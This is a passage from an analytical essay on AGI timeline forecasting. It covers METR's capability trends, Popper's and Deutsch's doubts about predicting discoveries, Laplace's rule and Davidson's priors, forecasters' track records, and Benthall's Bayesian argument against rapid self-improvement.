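METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deutsch's objection about judges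 applies most strongly to tasks like these. If progress on them stays slow, an exponential trend in programming may continue for years without leading to general intelligence.

### Forecasters who expect a breakthrough

Deutsch, by contrast, called general intelligence inevitable but very hard to build, and saw no sign that it was imminent, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of his talk. He gives no date, which is consistent with thinking that building it depends on an idea nobody has had.

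Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also think larger language models won't be enough, but they are looking for other designs rather than a philosophy of knowledge. LeCun favours systems that learn how the physical world behaves and use that to plan. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Engineers could discover either kind of design by experiment, so a forecaster who agrees with LeCun or Marcus has less reason to expect a long delay than one who agrees with Deutsch.

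In a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. The survey predates the systems of 2026, and some respondents may have changed their minds.

Disagreements about definitions can affect forecasts as much as disagreements about breakthroughs. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When asked instead when machines would be able to take over every occupation completely, the researchers gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two dates should be close, because an occupation consists of tasks. At the other extreme, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*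 quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggesting that people may one day date the creation of general intelligence to about September 2026, and perhaps to GPT-6 Astra.

### Can anyone predict a discovery?

Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on what people come to know, and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point with the wheel. If someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years, she has to explain what a wheel is, and in doing so she invents it.

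The argument applies most directly to predicting what an idea will be. The same Stone Age forecaster could predict that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads, without knowing how. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. He later changed this to every two years, and the growth continued for decades through inventions that he couldn't have described in 1965.

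Trends like Moore's law are easier to extend because they combine many small discoveries. An insurer can estimate quite accurately how many of its 100,000 customers will die next year, but not whether a particular customer will. A forecaster is in a similar position if general intelligence needs thousands of ordinary improvements. If it needs one particular idea, she is predicting a single event, and the trend may be of little help. So how much trust a trend deserves depends partly on whether a breakthrough is needed, which the forecasters also disagree about.

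If discoveries are unpredictable, as Popper argued, nobody can be confident that one is far away. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as moonshine. Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. So if the missing piece is a single idea that would come without warning, Deutsch's remark that nothing suggests general intelligence is imminent is weak evidence that it isn't.

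### Probabilities for something that happens once

Another objection is that a unique event has no well-founded probability. If a probability is a frequency, such as the share of heads in a thousand coin tosses, then "a 49% chance by 2035" has no clear meaning, because people will build the first generally intelligent machine only once.

An unprecedented event can still be predictable. Astronomers who saw a moon-sized rock heading for Earth could be confident of a catastrophe, although no such thing had happened in human history, because they would know the relevant physics from other cases. AI forecasters, however, disagree about what mechanism produces general intelligence and whether existing methods contain that mechanism.

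More data may not settle a disagreement of that kind. Suppose one theory implies that existing methods are enough and another implies that a breakthrough is needed, but both predict with equal confidence that models will keep improving at programming. If models do improve, a Bayesian's odds between the two theories don't change, however many programming tests she sees.

The forecaster needs a test for which the two theories predict different results. Suppose that if the first theory is right, there is a 60% chance that within two years models will design tests METR's staff find useful, and that if the second is right, the chance is 10%. If models did this, her odds that no breakthrough is needed would rise from even to 6 to 1, or from 50% to about 86%. With the earlier invented figures, her forecast would rise from 32.5% to about 52%. So the objection about unique events doesn't rule out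 reasonable forecasts, but it does mean that a forecaster should be able to name the observations that would change her mind.

### Counting the failed years

A forecaster could also ignore the details of AI research and count how long people have been trying. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if people have failed for n years, the probability that they will succeed within the next m years is m / (n + m + 1). AI research began in earnest in 1956, so by 2026 there had been 70 failed years, which gives a probability of 10/81, or 12.3%, for the next ten years. If the forecaster counts only from 2012, when deep learning had its breakthrough in image recognition, there are 14 failed years and the probability is 10/25, or 40%.

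Although the two answers use the same rule, they differ by a factor of more than three because the rule doesn't specify when the attempts began. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found the same problem when he estimated the probability of general intelligence by 2036. Laplace's rule gives 20% if the count starts in 1956, with 64 failures since then, 7% if it starts in 1800, and 43% if it starts in 2000.

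Davidson's more serious complaint is that the rule starts out absurdly optimistic. It would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on how long each attempt is assumed to last, falling to 83% for two years and rising to 99% for one month.

His remedy is to choose a more sensible probability for the first year. He considered how long it has taken to develop other ambitious technologies, among other comparisons, and settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central value of 1 in 300. If the first-year probability is 1/N, the chance of success in the next m years becomes m / (N + n + m − 1). Laplace's rule is the case in which N is 2. For the ten years after 2026, the results are:

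| Probability for the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12.3% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

With the lower starting probabilities, the forecast depends little on the start date but heavily on the starting probability chosen. Davidson's remedy makes the forecast more reasonable but leaves it dependent on a prior, which is the weakness critics of Bayesianism would expect.

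He also tried counting researchers' work or computation instead of years. Both have been growing quickly, so this method counts more attempts in the next decade than counting years does, and the probability rises by a factor of two to four. Combining these approaches, and allowing a 10% initial chance that general intelligence is impossible, he estimated a probability of about 8% by 2036. Other reasonable choices gave 1% to 18%. He defined general intelligence strictly, as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost.

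A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of the report, called the approach useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" that could have a sensible probability. Davidson accepts that research isn't really a series of independent attempts, but argues that his results depend mainly on his inputs. He also deliberately left out all evidence about how close researchers are to general machine intelligence, so his 8% was a starting point, and someone who accepts the evidence from the systems of 2026 should have moved far from it.

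### How well have forecasters done?

Forecasters can be scored even when each event happens only once. If someone gives a 70% probability to each of a hundred different events, about seventy should happen. Log loss can also score a forecast of a single event, and it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

Early predictions about AI have a poor record. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions were much like non-experts'.

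Forecasters have also been too cautious. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted that the best model would score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, by the middle of 2022, but the actual score was about 50%. Experts' long-range forecasts can be unstable too. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which they expected machines to do every task better than humans moved 13 years closer, according to the survey by Grace and colleagues.

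The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, described a rapid path to superintelligence in enough detail to make its predictions unusually easy to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. The scenario was too fast, but much closer than a prediction of no progress would have been.

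The group then erred in the other direction. In August 2026, even its fastest model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. If METR's report is right, the log loss on that forecast is at least 3.2, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. Other specialists were surprised too. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

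The group moved its dates earlier three times, in April, August and November. A Bayesian's forecasts shouldn't drift in a predictable direction, but three moves would all go the same way a quarter of the time even if each was equally likely to go either way. These moves are too few to show a bias, though they do suggest that a date from this group could move by a year or more when the next important evidence arrives.

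These scores give more reason to trust short-term forecasts of measurable results than predictions of when general intelligence will arrive. A forecaster may predict next year's test results well and still be wrong about whether progress on those tests leads to general intelligence. But the same poor record also counts against confident predictions that general intelligence is decades away.

### A Bayesian argument against rapid self-improvement

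The shortest forecasts rely on AI speeding up its own development. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used a Bayesian model of an agent to argue that this process has limits. He was answering Nick Bostrom, who had suggested that a machine able to improve itself might become vastly more intelligent in a short time. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the resistance to improvement:

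dI/dt = O / R

How fast a machine's intelligence grows depends on how its recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, changes. Suppose intelligence starts at 1 and grows each year by the effort put into improving it divided by recalcitrance, and that effort always equals intelligence. If recalcitrance stays at 1, intelligence doubles every year and reaches 1,024 after ten years. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, because the easy improvements come first, intelligence grows by 1 a year and reaches only 11 in the same time.

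Benthall looked for an answer in prediction, which he considered an essential part of intelligence. He listed four ways in which a Bayesian agent could predict better:

- **Accuracy.** It could carry out the Bayesian calculation more exactly, but no agent can do better than a perfect calculation.
- **Speed.** It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- **The prior.** It could start with better expectations. But the prior is by definition whatever the agent hasn't learned from data, so Benthall held that it can't improve its prior by reasoning.
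- **Data.** It could collect better data, which requires interacting with the world and may become harder as it goes on.

He concluded that an agent can't improve very far by rewriting its own program, and would need better hardware and data. He didn't consider the argument decisive, and suggested that people worried about AI should focus more on who controls data.

The limits Benthall describes may be very far away. A perfect Bayesian calculation over all programs is impossible, so a real machine could keep getting closer to it for a long time. A limit on how capable machines can eventually become also implies little about how quickly the next few improvements could come. His claim about the prior is true of an ideal Bayesian agent, but a machine that builds its successor can try many network designs, each with a different inductive bias, and keep the one that predicts best. In Benthall's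 terms this is learning from data, though the machine may already have the data it needs.

METR's findings don't directly contradict Benthall, because Anthropic's researchers still direct the work and the company keeps adding computers and data. His argument would count against much faster progress only if computers and data became the bottleneck. It also depends on treating a machine as a Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. Someone who rejects that as a description of real minds, as Ngo does, can't use his argument to predict slow progress.
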